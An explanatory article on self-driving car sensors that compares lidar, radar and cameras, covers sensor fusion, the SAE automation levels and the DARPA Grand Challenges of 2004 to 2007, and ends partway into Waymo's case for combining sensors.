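# Lidar or cameras: what self-driving cars show about sensors and AI

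## How a self-driving car senses the road and decides what to do

A self-driving car measures its surroundings with sensors, and its software turns those measurements into steering, braking and acceleration. Companies disagree about which sensors are needed. Most combine cameras with radar, which sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Tesla uses only cameras. It relies on learned models, which are neural networks trained on data rather than programmed with hand-written rules, to infer from images what radar and lidar would measure.

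Both designs carry passengers in Austin, Texas, with nobody at the wheel. Eric Gay's Associated Press photograph *Tesla Cybercab* (2026) shows a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, passing a Tesla Cybercab downtown on 3 September 2026. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. *A Storm of Cybercabs* (Condon, 2026) describes its driving system as camera-only, whereas Waymo adds radar and lidar. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla drove 438,000 miles in Austin in the week ending 18 October with no safety monitor aboard (an employee in the car who can stop it or take over). Waymo averaged about 406,000 miles a week there from April to June. Because the periods differ, these figures do not show which company drives more in the city. Across the United States, Waymo drives about seven times as many driverless miles as Tesla.

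What lidar and radar can add beyond cameras and a good enough model depends partly on physics and partly on how the software uses each measurement.

### From measurements to steering

SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes the field's standard vocabulary, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It divides driving into subtasks: steering, controlling speed, detecting and classifying what is on the road, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The definition excludes choosing a destination. Engineers commonly arrange the software for these subtasks as a loop of perception, prediction, planning and control.

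Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second, about 34 miles per hour, behind a cyclist who is approaching a parked van. Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the scene: a cyclist 30 m ahead moving at 5 m/s, the parked van, the edges of the lane, a green signal. Prediction assigns probabilities to what each road user will do over the next few seconds. The cyclist will probably swing left around the van, but might stop. Planning compares possible paths and speeds for the car, rejects those that come too close to any likely position of the cyclist, and picks the best of the rest. Control converts that path into a steering angle and a brake pressure, and corrects the car when it drifts. The loop then repeats with new data. If it runs ten times a second, the car travels 1.5 m between rounds.

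An error at any stage can cause a crash. If perception places the cyclist a metre too far to the right, even a sound planner will choose an unsafe path. The planner may do the same if perception is perfect but prediction assigns almost no probability to the cyclist swinging around the van.

In early systems, engineers wrote rules for every stage. One rule might label any upright cluster of lidar points of a certain height and width as a pedestrian, and another might keep the car two seconds behind the one in front. Such rules work where engineers can list the cases in advance, but streets produce cases that nobody listed. A learned model learns from examples instead. Training adjusts its internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its outputs closely match the examples. Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, dates the shift to learned models in computer vision to 2012, when a neural network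 called AlexNet won a prominent image-recognition contest. Perception was the natural place to begin, because people can label a cyclist in a picture far more easily than they can write down what a cyclist looks like. Miller reports that Waymo now uses learned models for perception, prediction and planning.

Engineers train an end-to-end model as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving path or controls. Training adjusts every layer to reduce the error in the final output, so the early layers learn to extract whatever helps the driving, whether or not it matches a category that a person would have named. Such a model can use a cyclist's glance over the shoulder as evidence of a coming swerve, while a modular system loses that evidence if its perception module passes on only a position, a speed and the word "cyclist". But an end-to-end model is harder to diagnose. When a modular system brakes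 for no reason, engineers can check whether it misread the scene or chose badly. They can recover some of this information from an end-to-end model by training it to output the objects it has detected alongside its path, so Miller's argument that they cannot tell whether it braked for a red light, a pedestrian or an irrelevant pattern in the image is somewhat too strong.

The two designs also overlap. Miller reports that Waymo trains its components jointly, passing errors back through all of them, but keeps separate networks for perception and planning. End-to-end models can also use sensors other than cameras. Wayve, a British company, trains end-to-end models and sometimes adds radar. Tesla chose both a camera-only system and an end-to-end model, but evidence for one choice is not evidence for the other.

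### Lidar

A lidar sends out a short laser pulse and times the reflection. Light travels at c, about 300 million metres per second, and covers the distance twice, so a round trip of t seconds puts the target at

d = ct/2.

A lidar pulse returns from a target 100 m away after about 667 nanoseconds. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 cm, whether the target is 10 m or 100 m away. Lidar is attractive because this error does not grow with range.

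The sensor also records the direction in which each pulse left, which combines with the distance to give a point in space. Sweeping the beam across the scene produces a cloud of points, a three-dimensional outline of everything that reflected the laser. Since a lidar supplies its own light, it works in complete darkness. It can also detect an object that no model has been trained on, because a return from 40 m means that something is there.

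Lidar's points are sparse, though. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving systems, lists low vertical resolution and gaps between layers among lidar's drawbacks. Two beams 0.2 degrees apart at the sensor are 35 cm apart at 100 m, so a standing adult at that distance would intercept about five layers. The same study also lists poor detection of dark and mirror-like objects. Dark paint absorbs most of the pulse, and a polished panel can reflect it away from the sensor. Fog, heavy rain and snow scatter the light, which weakens real returns and adds false ones. Lidar cannot distinguish a red traffic light from a green one. Most lidars also do not measure speed directly, so software has to infer it from how the points move between sweeps.

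### Radar

Radar measures distance with radio waves, and it measures speed directly. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the type that cars commonly use, frequency-modulated continuous-wave radar, which measures the distance, velocity and horizontal angle of each object. The radar transmits a signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing signal is at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the delay and therefore the distance.

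Motion also shifts the echo's frequency through the Doppler effect, which makes a siren sound higher as it approaches. For an object closing at speed v and a radar transmitting at frequency f₀, the shift is 2vf₀/c. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, a closing speed of 10 m/s raises the echo's frequency by about 5,100 hertz. The radar compares many sweeps sent in quick succession to separate the effect of motion from the effect of distance. Only motion along the line of sight causes the shift, so a car crossing at right angles produces almost none, however fast it is going.

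Radar measures direction poorly. The smallest angle an antenna can resolve is roughly the radar's wavelength divided by the antenna's width. At 77 gigahertz the wavelength is 3.9 mm, so an antenna 10 cm wide resolves about 2.2 degrees. At a distance of 100 m, that is nearly 4 m, which is wider than a typical traffic lane. A radar of this size can detect an object 100 m ahead but may not show whether it is in the lane or on the shoulder. Doppler measurements help separate a moving car from its background, but they cannot distinguish a stopped lorry from a guardrail or an overhead sign, because all three approach at the self-driving car's own speed. Larger antenna arrays resolve smaller angles but cost more.

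An object's material also affects its radar echo. According to *AD²*, metal strengthens the echo, while wood is almost transparent to radar. Weather affects radar much less than it affects light, and researchers agree on this more than on any other comparison between the sensors. Radar still has its own faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies faults across sensor types, cites work on dirt that weakens radar signals and on slightly misaligned radars, as well as on interference between lidars.

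### Cameras and the problem of depth

A camera is a passive sensor, which means it records light from other sources. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, each pixel near the centre of the image covers a thousandth of a radian. That is 10 cm at a distance of 100 m, compared with 35 cm between the lidar layers described above and almost 4 m for the radar. Cameras also record colour, so they can pick up brake lights, traffic signals, painted lines and the text on signs.

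The obvious weakness of cameras is that they depend on outside light. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of sensor combinations, lists night driving and direct sun as conditions in which cameras can perform poorly. Headlights help most with things that reflect well, such as signs. Miller says pedestrians in dark clothing and debris on the road are harder to detect.

The subtler weakness is that an image contains no distances. Each pixel records the light from one direction, and a small object nearby can fill the same pixels as a large one far away. One remedy is stereo vision, which uses two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one in nearly the same position. Engineers call the difference the disparity. With focal length f in pixels, a baseline B between the cameras, and d now standing for the disparity,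 similar triangles give the depth:

Z = fB/d.

Disparity shrinks as distance grows, so a fixed mistake in measuring it does more and more damage. Differentiating the formula gives a depth error of roughly Z² × (disparity error)/(fB). The square is what hurts: doubling the distance quadruples the error. For f = 1,000 pixels, a baseline of 0.3 m and a disparity error of a quarter of a pixel, the numbers are:

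| Distance | Disparity | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 12 pixels | about 0.5 m |
| 50 m | 6 pixels | about 2 m |
| 100 m | 3 pixels | about 8 m |

Moving the cameras farther apart reduces the error in proportion. Placing them 1.5 m apart, close to the width of a car, would cut the error from 8 m to about 1.7 m. But the mounts would then have to hold the cameras very still relative to each other. If one camera turns by just 0.07 degrees relative to the other, the disparity changes by about 1.2 pixels, which again produces an error of about 8 m at 100 m.

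These figures cover only the geometry of a stereo pair. They can't be used to predict how accurately a modern camera-only system judges distance, because its networks also use motion, context and the known sizes of objects. Size alone gives a usable estimate. A car 1.5 m tall is 15 pixels tall in this camera's image at 100 m, and a one-pixel error changes the estimate by about 7 m. The method fails when the system uses the wrong size for an object, as when it mistakes a child for a distant adult. Motion shows how soon the car will reach an object, which is often more useful than the distance. If the object's image grows by 10% in a second, the car will reach it about ten seconds later at the present closing speed, and this can be calculated without knowing the distance.

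Judging distance from motion takes time, however. In 1994 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns fitted two Mercedes sedans with cameras and an early automated driving system that judged distance by comparing successive frames. Miller writes that the system needed several frames to locate a car, so it failed when another driver cut in sharply. Miller worries that a present camera-only car that crests a hill and meets a stopped vehicle may also lose time estimating depth, which a lidar would not need to do. This concern applies to estimates from motion, but a stereo pair takes both its images at the same instant, and a network that recognises the back of a lorry can trigger braking before it has worked out the exact distance. The delay in practice therefore depends on which cues the model has learned to use.

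### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion means combining data from several kinds of sensor into one estimate of the scene. The simplest version is a weighted average. If two sensors estimate the same distance with independent errors of typical size s₁ and s₂, the best average weights each reading by 1/s². For a car 50 m away, with a stereo camera error of 2 m and a lidar error of 15 cm, the lidar reading gets more than 99% of the weight. The cameras mainly add information that the lidar lacks, such as what the object is and whether its brake lights are on. Radar and cameras also complement each other, with radar supplying range and closing speed and the camera supplying direction. The same averaging works with cameras alone. At 100 m, combining a stereo estimate with an error of 8 m and an estimate from the car's height with an error of 7 m reduces the error to about 5 m, provided that the two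 errors have separate causes.

That proviso matters because bad conditions often degrade several sensors together. Miller compares a Waymo and a Cybercab in an Austin rainstorm. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of detection methods, rates both cameras and lidar as poor in heavy rain, fog, snow or dust, and radar as very good. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* rates lidar more favorably, as accurate in many kinds of bad weather until rain, fog or snow becomes heavy. The two papers differ mostly on how bad the weather must be before lidar performs poorly. In a severe enough storm, Waymo's advantage would come largely from its radar. Lidar would add far more on a clear night, because darkness degrades only the cameras.

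Weighted averaging also depends on the software having the right error figure for each sensor. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) describes a car that passes a power transformer, whose electromagnetic interference makes the radar send false data. If the software gives those readings their usual weight, the fused estimate is worse than the camera's alone, so an additional sensor helps only if the software can recognise when to discount it. The study's goal is therefore to estimate how degraded each sensor's data has become.

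### Who is responsible for the driving

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, according to how the work divides between the human and the system.

| Level | SAE International's name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The human does all the driving |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The system steers or controls speed; the human does the rest and supervises |
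| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system steers and controls speed; the human watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system does all the driving within set limits; a human must take over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system does all the driving within set limits and reaches a safe stop by itself |
| 5 | Full driving automation | As Level 4, wherever a typically skilled human could drive |

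In everyday use, "driver assistance" covers any automation that a human must supervise at all times, although the standard reserves the phrase for Level 1. The driver-assistance systems at issue in the argument over sensors are Level 2, including Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the software Tesla sells to private owners. Robotaxis that operate without a driver are Level 4, which differs from Level 3 in requiring the car to reach a safe stop without human help. Miller mentions a Waymo robotaxi that met dense fog in San Francisco, found a place to pull over and suspended the trip.

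The "set limits" are a car's service area, the places and conditions in which it is allowed to operate. SAE International calls this the operational design domain, and it can include weather, time of day, speed and type of road as well as a boundary on a map. According to the SAE standard, business reasons such as revenue and risk management can also set the limits, so a small service area does not necessarily mean weak technology.

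The manufacturer assigns a car's automation level by specifying what the system is for and what the human must do, so the levels don't rank skill. SAE International states that a car's level can't be determined by observing it. A Level 2 car might drive for weeks without needing correction and still be Level 2, because its maker requires someone to watch the road. Good supervised driving is therefore weak evidence about driverless operation, in which no one is there to catch the rare mistake.

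### Measuring, inferring and running a service

People arguing about lidar often confuse three questions that an example from SAE International helps to separate. A Level 4 car stops because it detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A person in a remote office looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed.

Physics determines what a sensor can measure. A lidar could measure a plastic bag's distance and height to within centimetres, even in the dark, but no improvement in the laser would establish that the bag is empty. A model has to infer that, and whether it can depends on its training data and on clues such as the way the plastic moves in the wind. Cameras capture most of those clues, but a model can still miss them even with perfect images.

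The safety of the service depends on more than the sensors and the model. In the example, neither resolved the problem. The car stayed out of trouble because it stopped when the object looked too large, and because the operator employed someone to answer. A company can make up for mediocre inference with low speeds, a small service area and frequent stops, though this frustrates passengers and delays the traffic behind. A car with excellent sensors can still crash because of bad planning.

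Sensors, models and driving services each need a different kind of evidence. Engineers can test a sensor against targets at known distances, and they can compare models by running them on the same recorded data. They can test a service only by driving in traffic, and the resulting crash rate reflects the maps, service area, training data and remote staff as well as the sensors.

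## The DARPA Grand Challenges of 2004 to 2007 and what made robots finish

Between 2004 and 2007, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held three races for driverless cars. Congress wanted a third of the military's ground vehicles to operate without crews by 2015, and DARPA offered prize money to speed up development. The races are relevant to the debate over sensors because all the finalists in a given year drove under the same rules, each with its own mix of sensors and software.

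| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | Mojave Desert, about 150 miles | Mojave Desert, 132 miles | Mock town with traffic, about 53 miles |
| Finalists | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Best result | Sandstorm, 7.32 miles | Stanley, 6 h 54 min | Boss, 4 h 10 min |

In 2004 the best car covered about 5% of the course. In the next race, nineteen months later, five cars finished. The leading car in 2004 already had lidar, so the arrival of lidar can't explain the improvement.

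### The desert races

That car was Sandstorm, a converted Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University, which carried lidar, radar and stereo cameras. It left the road on a hairpin bend and got stuck on the embankment. Team DAD's pickup, which relied on stereo cameras, travelled 6.0 miles, the third-best distance. Bruce Hall, one of the two brothers behind the truck, told Scientific American that it reached a fork, headed between the branches and caught a football-sized rock under a front wheel. Its software had no rule for accelerating hard enough to climb over the rock. Tom Strat, DARPA's deputy programme manager, said that some cars followed their GPS route accurately but could not sense obstacles, while others sensed obstacles well but also reacted to ones that did not exist.

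Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg from Stanford University, won in October 2005 with fewer kinds of sensor than Sandstorm had carried the year before. It used five lidars from the German company SICK and one colour camera. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) report in *Stanley* that they tested a stereo pair of cameras 33 cm apart, which worked very well at short range but less accurately than the lidars. They left it out because it added little. Stanley also had two radars on its roof, but the team did not use them in the race because the software that read them kept stalling a computer during qualifying. DARPA had told teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically drive the whole course, and the Stanford team took this as a reason to treat the race as a software problem.

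Sandstorm raced in both 2004 and 2005, and finished second in 2005 in 7 h 5 min. Comparing its two runs is closer than comparing Sandstorm with Stanley, but Carnegie Mellon had 19 months between the races to change the hardware as well as the software.

The 2005 course also had an easier start. Both races mostly followed dirt roads, but the 2004 route had steep switchbacks near the start. In 2005 the opening miles were flat, and Stanley reached its top speed of 38 mph before mile 6. All but one of the 23 starters in 2005 went farther than Sandstorm had in 2004, and some of that improvement must come from the easier opening. The five finishes are better evidence of progress, since those cars also got through Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow mountain road near the end.

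### How Stanley's software used its lidars

Each of Stanley's lidars scanned a single line across the ground ahead. As the car moved forward, the software assembled these lines into a map and divided it into small cells. The simplest way to find obstacles is to mark a cell whenever two nearby points differ in height by more than a threshold, such as 15 cm.

The simple test can fail because the two points may come from different moments, and the car pitches and rolls in between. If the software's estimate of the car's tilt is wrong by 0.5 degrees, a point 30 m away shifts by about 26 cm, and flat ground looks like a step. On labelled terrain, the test marked 12.6% of the drivable ground as an obstacle. In one case the false obstacles forced the car off the road. A better positioning system would have kept the tilt error small enough, but according to Thrun and colleagues it would have cost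 hundreds of thousands of dollars.

They found a cheaper answer in the errors themselves, which grew with the time between the two scans. For heights Z₁ and Z₂ measured at times t₁ and t₂, the new software treated the height difference as normally distributed, with a variance proportional to |t₁ − t₂|. It marked an obstacle only if

P(|Z₁ − Z₂| > δ) > α,

where δ is the height threshold and α is a confidence threshold. A step of 20 cm between two points from almost the same instant is strong evidence of a rock. The same step between points a second apart may come only from the car's rocking.

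The team set δ, α and the error model's other parameters from human driving. A person drove only over clear ground. The software labelled the strip the car had covered as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles, then adjusted one parameter at a time to match the labels better. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground wrongly marked as an obstacle fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. The share of the side strips marked as obstacles barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.0%, so the software had not just stopped reporting obstacles. That share was low because most of the side strips were flat.

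False alarms fell by a factor of about 6,300 with the same five lidars. This is the best evidence from the races that software mattered more than sensors, although it doesn't measure how many rocks were missed.

### What the camera added

Stanley's lidars could detect obstacles only to about 22 m, which was enough for 25 mph. The team estimated that the car would need to reach 35 mph to complete the course in time. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so driving at 35 mph required roughly 43 m of clear view, and the colour camera supplied the extra range.

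To find the road in an image, the software started from a patch of ground 10 to 20 m ahead that the lidars had shown to be clear. It found that patch in the camera image and summarised its colours as a mixture of Gaussians, a small set of bell-shaped distributions. Then it looked farther up the image for pixels of similar colour and marked them as drivable if they connected to the patch. The resulting map often reached 70 m ahead. The software updated the mixture with every image. If the colours changed abruptly, it added a new distribution and discarded the one with the least support. At the qualifying event, it adapted from pavement to grass in less than a second.

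The camera's map was too unreliable for steering. Beyond 50 m the software recognised 69% of the drivable surface on flat desert roads and 55% on mountain roads. It also classed grass as undrivable until the car was on it. Stanley therefore used the camera only to choose its speed. If the software could not find a clear corridor within 40 m, the car slowed to 25 mph, which was slow enough to rely on the lidars alone.

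Thrun and colleagues estimate that Stanley would have finished in about 7 h 5 min without the camera, roughly the same time as Sandstorm. The camera may have made the difference in winning the race, but Stanley could probably have completed the course without it. The camera software could not have worked without the lidars, because it learned what the road looked like from ground that the lidars had already checked.

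Thrun says in *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge* that Stanley relied heavily on machine learning and probabilistic modelling. The learning was modest by later standards, limited to fitting a few parameters and some colour distributions. The finished software could not tell tall grass from rocks.

Stanley's reliability also improved through months of testing. In December 2004 it averaged about a mile between failures that required a human to take over. By July 2005 the average was 20 miles, and it drove the last 418 miles before qualifying without such a failure. Most of the common failures had been software problems.

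The cars that dropped out in 2005 support the same conclusion. According to accounts of the race, about seven of the 18 retirements were caused by problems with software, steering control or the handling of GPS. Another five were mostly mechanical, such as a burnt-out brake motor. Only two involved the sensors that detect obstacles. Dust caused false detections on one car, and a loose wire disabled another's lidar. Four have no recorded cause. Princeton University's Prospect Eleven, which found obstacles with stereo cameras alone, stopped after 10 miles because a bug slowed its steering and throttle control, so its retirement is poor evidence against cameras.

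### How chance affected the 2005 result

Stanley's win is weaker evidence than the five finishes, because the order depended partly on engine trouble in a rival car. Carnegie Mellon's other car, H1ghlander, started first and led for much of the race before it lost power. DARPA stopped it at mile 101.5 so that Stanley could pass.

Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* describes how Carnegie Mellon prepared. After receiving the route, staff went through it by hand and assigned a speed category to each segment, and at least four people checked every part. The team's leader, William "Red" Whittaker, then chose a target time for each car, 6.3 hours for H1ghlander and 7.0 for Sandstorm. The planning software adjusted the speeds to match. Sandstorm finished within about five minutes of its target. H1ghlander took 7 hours 14 minutes, but would have beaten Stanley by more than half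 an hour if it had met its target.

The cause of H1ghlander's engine trouble was unknown for 12 years. Robohub's *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures* (2017) reports that it was probably a small electronic controller for the fuel injectors, which may have been damaged when H1ghlander rolled over. Pressing on the part made the engine lose power or fail. Had it worked, Carnegie Mellon would probably have won, and people might now remember the race as a victory for careful route preparation. (Robohub says Stanley beat H1ghlander by 11 minutes, but that was its margin over Sandstorm. H1ghlander was 20 minutes behind.)

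### The lidar that came out of the races

The Hall brothers, whose company Velodyne made loudspeakers, drew a different lesson from the 2004 race than the Stanford team did. In The American Surveyor's *Laser Scanning* (2008), Bruce Hall says the race left them unhappy with stereo vision, so they turned to lidar. Their truck had taken neither branch of a fork, which did not obviously point to a problem with stereo vision. Their 2005 car, the one with the loose lidar wire, retired after 26 miles.

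For the 2007 race, Velodyne sold teams a lidar for $75,000. Its 64 lasers spun in a cylinder on the car's roof and measured about a million points a second all around the car. Stanley's five lidars together had measured about 68,000 points a second, all ahead of the car.

The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, took place on a former air force base in Victorville, California. Cars had to merge, park, take turns at four-way stops and find their way around blocked roads while obeying California traffic law. About 50 human-driven cars shared the course with the 11 finalists. Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe from Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Racing team, won, beating Stanford's Junior by 19 minutes. Virginia Tech's Odin came third.

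Velodyne told The American Surveyor that 12 of the 35 semi-finalists and seven of the 11 finalists used its lidar. Seven of the 12 cars with a Velodyne reached the final, compared with four of the 23 without one. If the lidar made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 50. But teams that could spend $75,000 on one sensor usually had more of everything else, and DARPA had given some of them up to $1 million each. The *DARPA Urban Challenge Technical Report* also describes a car, built by Austin Robot Technology, that had a Velodyne and did not reach the final.

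By the usual count, five of the six finishers, all but Odin, carried a Velodyne. So five of the seven finalists with a Velodyne completed the course, compared with one of the four without. With so few cars, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

The experience of MIT, whose car Talos came fourth, is more persuasive than these counts. According to Hizook's *MIT's DARPA Urban Grand Challenge*, the team planned a low-cost design with many $6,000 SICK lidars, cheap cameras and radars, but its success depended on the Velodyne and on a positioning unit that cost as much or more. However, Odin finished only 26 minutes behind Boss using lidars other than the Velodyne. The race gives good reason to think that a dense, all-round lidar made town driving easier, but it does not show that a team needed one. It also did not test cameras alone, because all six finishers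 used lidar.

### What Boss and Junior did with the data

Junior used the Velodyne as its main sensor for obstacles. In *Junior*, Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues (2008) first considered a test based on differences in height, like Stanley's. The test could find pedestrians, signposts and cars, but it couldn't find kerbs without many false alarms because the Velodyne's errors were too large.

The team compared distances instead. As the lidar spins, each beam traces a ring on flat ground. Suppose the sensor is 2 m high and one beam reaches the ground 20 m away. A beam pointing 0.4 degrees higher lands about 1.5 m farther out. If a 15 cm kerb stands at 20 m, it blocks the higher beam, and both beams return nearly the same distance. The two points differ in height by only about 14 cm, but the gap between the rings has shrunk from 1.5 m to almost nothing, which is far easier to detect. The car's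 roll also squeezes the rings on one side, so to allow for this the software based the expected gap on the measured distance rather than on which laser had fired.

Montemerlo and colleagues knew of no time in the race when Junior hit an obstacle or ran over a kerb. Both the sensor and the software contributed to this. The Velodyne gathered a three-dimensional view in a fraction of a second, which avoided much of the drift between scans that Stanley's software had to model. It also introduced new errors that required new software to overcome.

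To find moving traffic, Junior's software reduced the lidar data to a flat outline of the nearest obstacles in each direction and compared outlines from slightly different times. If something now occupied a space that had been empty, the software generated many possible vehicles of different sizes and speeds and kept those that matched later scans. It usually locked on to a vehicle within three sightings. The method worked with any of three types of lidar on the car, so it did not depend on the Velodyne.

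Both cars also needed lidar to stay in their lanes, because GPS and the road maps were too inaccurate. Downward-facing lidars picked up painted lines, which reflect more light than the road surface, and the software shifted the car's estimated position to match. Junior's corrections often reached a metre. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008) report in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* that Boss's corrections peaked at 2.5 m, and that without this system the car would probably have spent a significant amount of time off the road or in the wrong lane.

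Boss carried several types of lidar as well as radar and cameras. Its designers relied mainly on lidar and radar, partly because of the team's skills and partly because they believed direct measurements of distance and speed would help more in this race than camera images. The images held richer information but were harder to interpret. That judgement depended on the computer vision of 2007, and better models could overturn it. Despite this preference, the team concluded that no sensor on the market was sufficient for town driving. The Velodyne lidar came closest, but its angular resolution was too coarse at long range.

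Boss made several mistakes in the final, and they had different origins:

- Where a dirt road met a paved one, it stopped for a long time because a calibration error in the Velodyne made the ground look like an obstacle.
- It swerved towards a concrete barrier after its software misjudged the direction of a partly hidden vehicle, which seemed to be entering its lane.
- At a stop line it waited behind a car that had already left, because the planner had failed to update the positions of moving vehicles. It eventually made a U-turn and drove an extra 2.7 km.

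The first fault came from a sensor, the second from interpreting incomplete data and the third from planning. Boss won because it recovered from all of them. When it made no progress, its software tried increasingly unusual manoeuvres until one worked. The abstract of *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (2009) calls this ability to handle abnormal situations and system glitches an essential part of its success. Team members interviewed for Electronic Design's *Boss Collects $2 Million Paycheck In DARPA Urban Challenge* credited a tool that replayed the sensor data alongside the car's decisions, so they could find and fix bad behaviour quickly. They also tested Boss over more than 3,000 km and checked it against a book of more than 250 driving situations.

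Both cars in the collision between Talos and Cornell's Skynet carried Velodyne lidar. According to MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge Plays by Different Rules* (2007), Skynet had stopped in the road. Talos approached from behind, classed it as a stationary object and pulled out to pass. Skynet moved off as Talos was returning to the lane, and the two cars touched. Talos had detected Skynet in good time, but its software did not allow for a stopped car starting again. A more precise distance measurement would not have corrected that. Both cars went on to finish.

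Boss had a similar weakness. Its software treated an object as a vehicle if the object had recently moved and was in a lane or a car park. Boss would therefore wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car while its software processed the data to distinguish them. Urmson and colleagues concluded that human-level driving would need a much richer description of the scene.

### What a prize race measures

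The races tested some things well. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) points out that no one could drive the desert courses beforehand. A team therefore could not win by memorising the route. Nobody could help a car over a difficult stretch of desert, and a serious error usually put it out of the race.

DARPA also removed much of the difficulty of driving. Two hours before the 2005 race, it gave each team a file of 2,935 points that set out the route, the width of the permitted corridor and the speed limits, so Stanley did not have to plan a route. Limits calculated in advance set Stanley's speed for 68% of the course, and on the rest it slowed down in response to its sensors. It still could not have relied on the file alone. In Beer Bottle Pass it drove on average 66 cm to the right of the corridor's centre, and the team suspected that following the centre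 line would have been fatal in many places.

Finalists in 2007 received a digital map of lanes and stop signs, and an aerial photograph for correcting it. The course had no pedestrians or working traffic lights, and speed limits did not exceed 30 mph. Race officials could pause the cars, and they repeatedly paused Junior when it met traffic jams, largely why it almost never used its software for getting unstuck. Only three of the six finishers completed the course without human intervention.

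A single scored run is also a small sample. If a car covers 53 miles without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as one every 18 miles, at the usual 95% confidence level. Stanley's 418 test miles without a failure rule out only rates worse than about one in 140 miles. Human drivers in the United States cover tens of millions of miles for each road death. Showing that a car almost never fails, as the operator of a service must, therefore takes vastly more driving than showing in a race that it can drive a course.

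Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team in the 2007 race, proposed a test in which an observer watches aerial video of a car and guesses whether a human is driving. He predicted that within a couple of years the observer would be unable to tell. He may have been roughly right about ordinary driving, since DARPA's director thought many of the cars already passed. But such a video would show almost entirely ordinary driving, and would probably miss the rare moments that a driverless service depends on handling well.

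Boss's designers were more cautious. They listed pedestrians, traffic lights, varied weather and dense traffic among the problems still to solve. They knew of no method that could prove a car safe in a changing environment, and they warned that a fixed set of test situations makes it too easy to build a car that passes the tests but fails elsewhere. They also suggested letting a stuck car ask a person for help, which Boss might have done three times in the final, saving about 15 minutes. Remote staff now provide this help to robotaxis. *Towards Fully Autonomous Driving* (Levinson, Askeland and colleagues, 2011) returned to what a car needs to drive in unpredictable town traffic. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, almost 13 years after Boss's win.

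### From the races to Google

Google had sponsored both Boss and Junior. In 2009 it started a self-driving car project led by Thrun. Michael Montemerlo, Dmitri Dolgov and Anthony Levandowski, who had all worked on Junior, took part from early on. So did Chris Urmson, Boss's director of technology, who later led the project. It became Waymo in 2016, and Dolgov became co-chief executive in 2021. Other people from the races co-founded rival companies. Jesse Levinson of the Junior team co-founded the robotaxi company Zoox, and Kyle Vogt, who had taken part in the 2004 race, co-founded Cruise.

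Google's early cars carried a Velodyne lidar on the roof, as Boss and Junior had. The engineers had good reasons to keep a sensor that had worked for them, as software could then extract much less from camera images than it can now. But many of the same people had chosen lidar for the race cars, so Waymo's early use of it is not independent evidence for what the races had suggested.

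## Waymo's case for combining lidar, radar and cameras

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told the venture capital firm a16z that the car he worked on in 2007 carried radars, lidars and cameras, the same kinds of sensor Waymo uses today. The company is now on its sixth generation of hardware and hasn't dropped any of the three. Dolgov explained why in a talk at Startup School, an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. News outlets reported the talk in August 2026.

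He accepts that cameras alone are reasonable for a company that wants roughly human performance or a driver-assistance product, since humans drive with just their eyes. He also grants that more sensors make a system more complex. But CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quotes him as saying that for full autonomy well above human level, weak sensing leads to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

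### Why the curve might flatten

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. According to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), Dolgov's rule of thumb is that each extra nine takes about ten times as much effort as the one before. A team can therefore pick the design that improves fastest at first, assume the improvement will continue, and stall before reaching the reliability its product needs.

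A simple model shows how sensing could cause this. Suppose a car fails either because its software misjudges a scene that the sensors captured well, or because the sensors captured too little for any software to work with. Better software reduces only the software failures. With invented numbers, the failures per million miles might be:

| Software failures | Sensing failures | Total |
|---|---|---|
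| 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 |

The first tenfold improvement in software cuts the total almost tenfold, but the last cuts it by less than half. A company at the stage shown in the first row would see little sign of the limit it was heading for.

Dolgov's argument depends on where the curve flattens for cameras, but he gave no figure for it. Better cameras also lower that limit, and a better model may detect a pedestrian in an image where an older one detected only noise. In that case, the failure was partly due to software.

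The argument also depends on how safe a driverless car has to be. Dolgov treats full autonomy and strongly superhuman safety as one target, but a regulator could allow driverless cars that are only about as safe as human drivers. He concedes that cameras might be enough for those. Electrek goes further than his quoted words when it concludes that cameras are not enough for any driverless car.

### Waymo's examples

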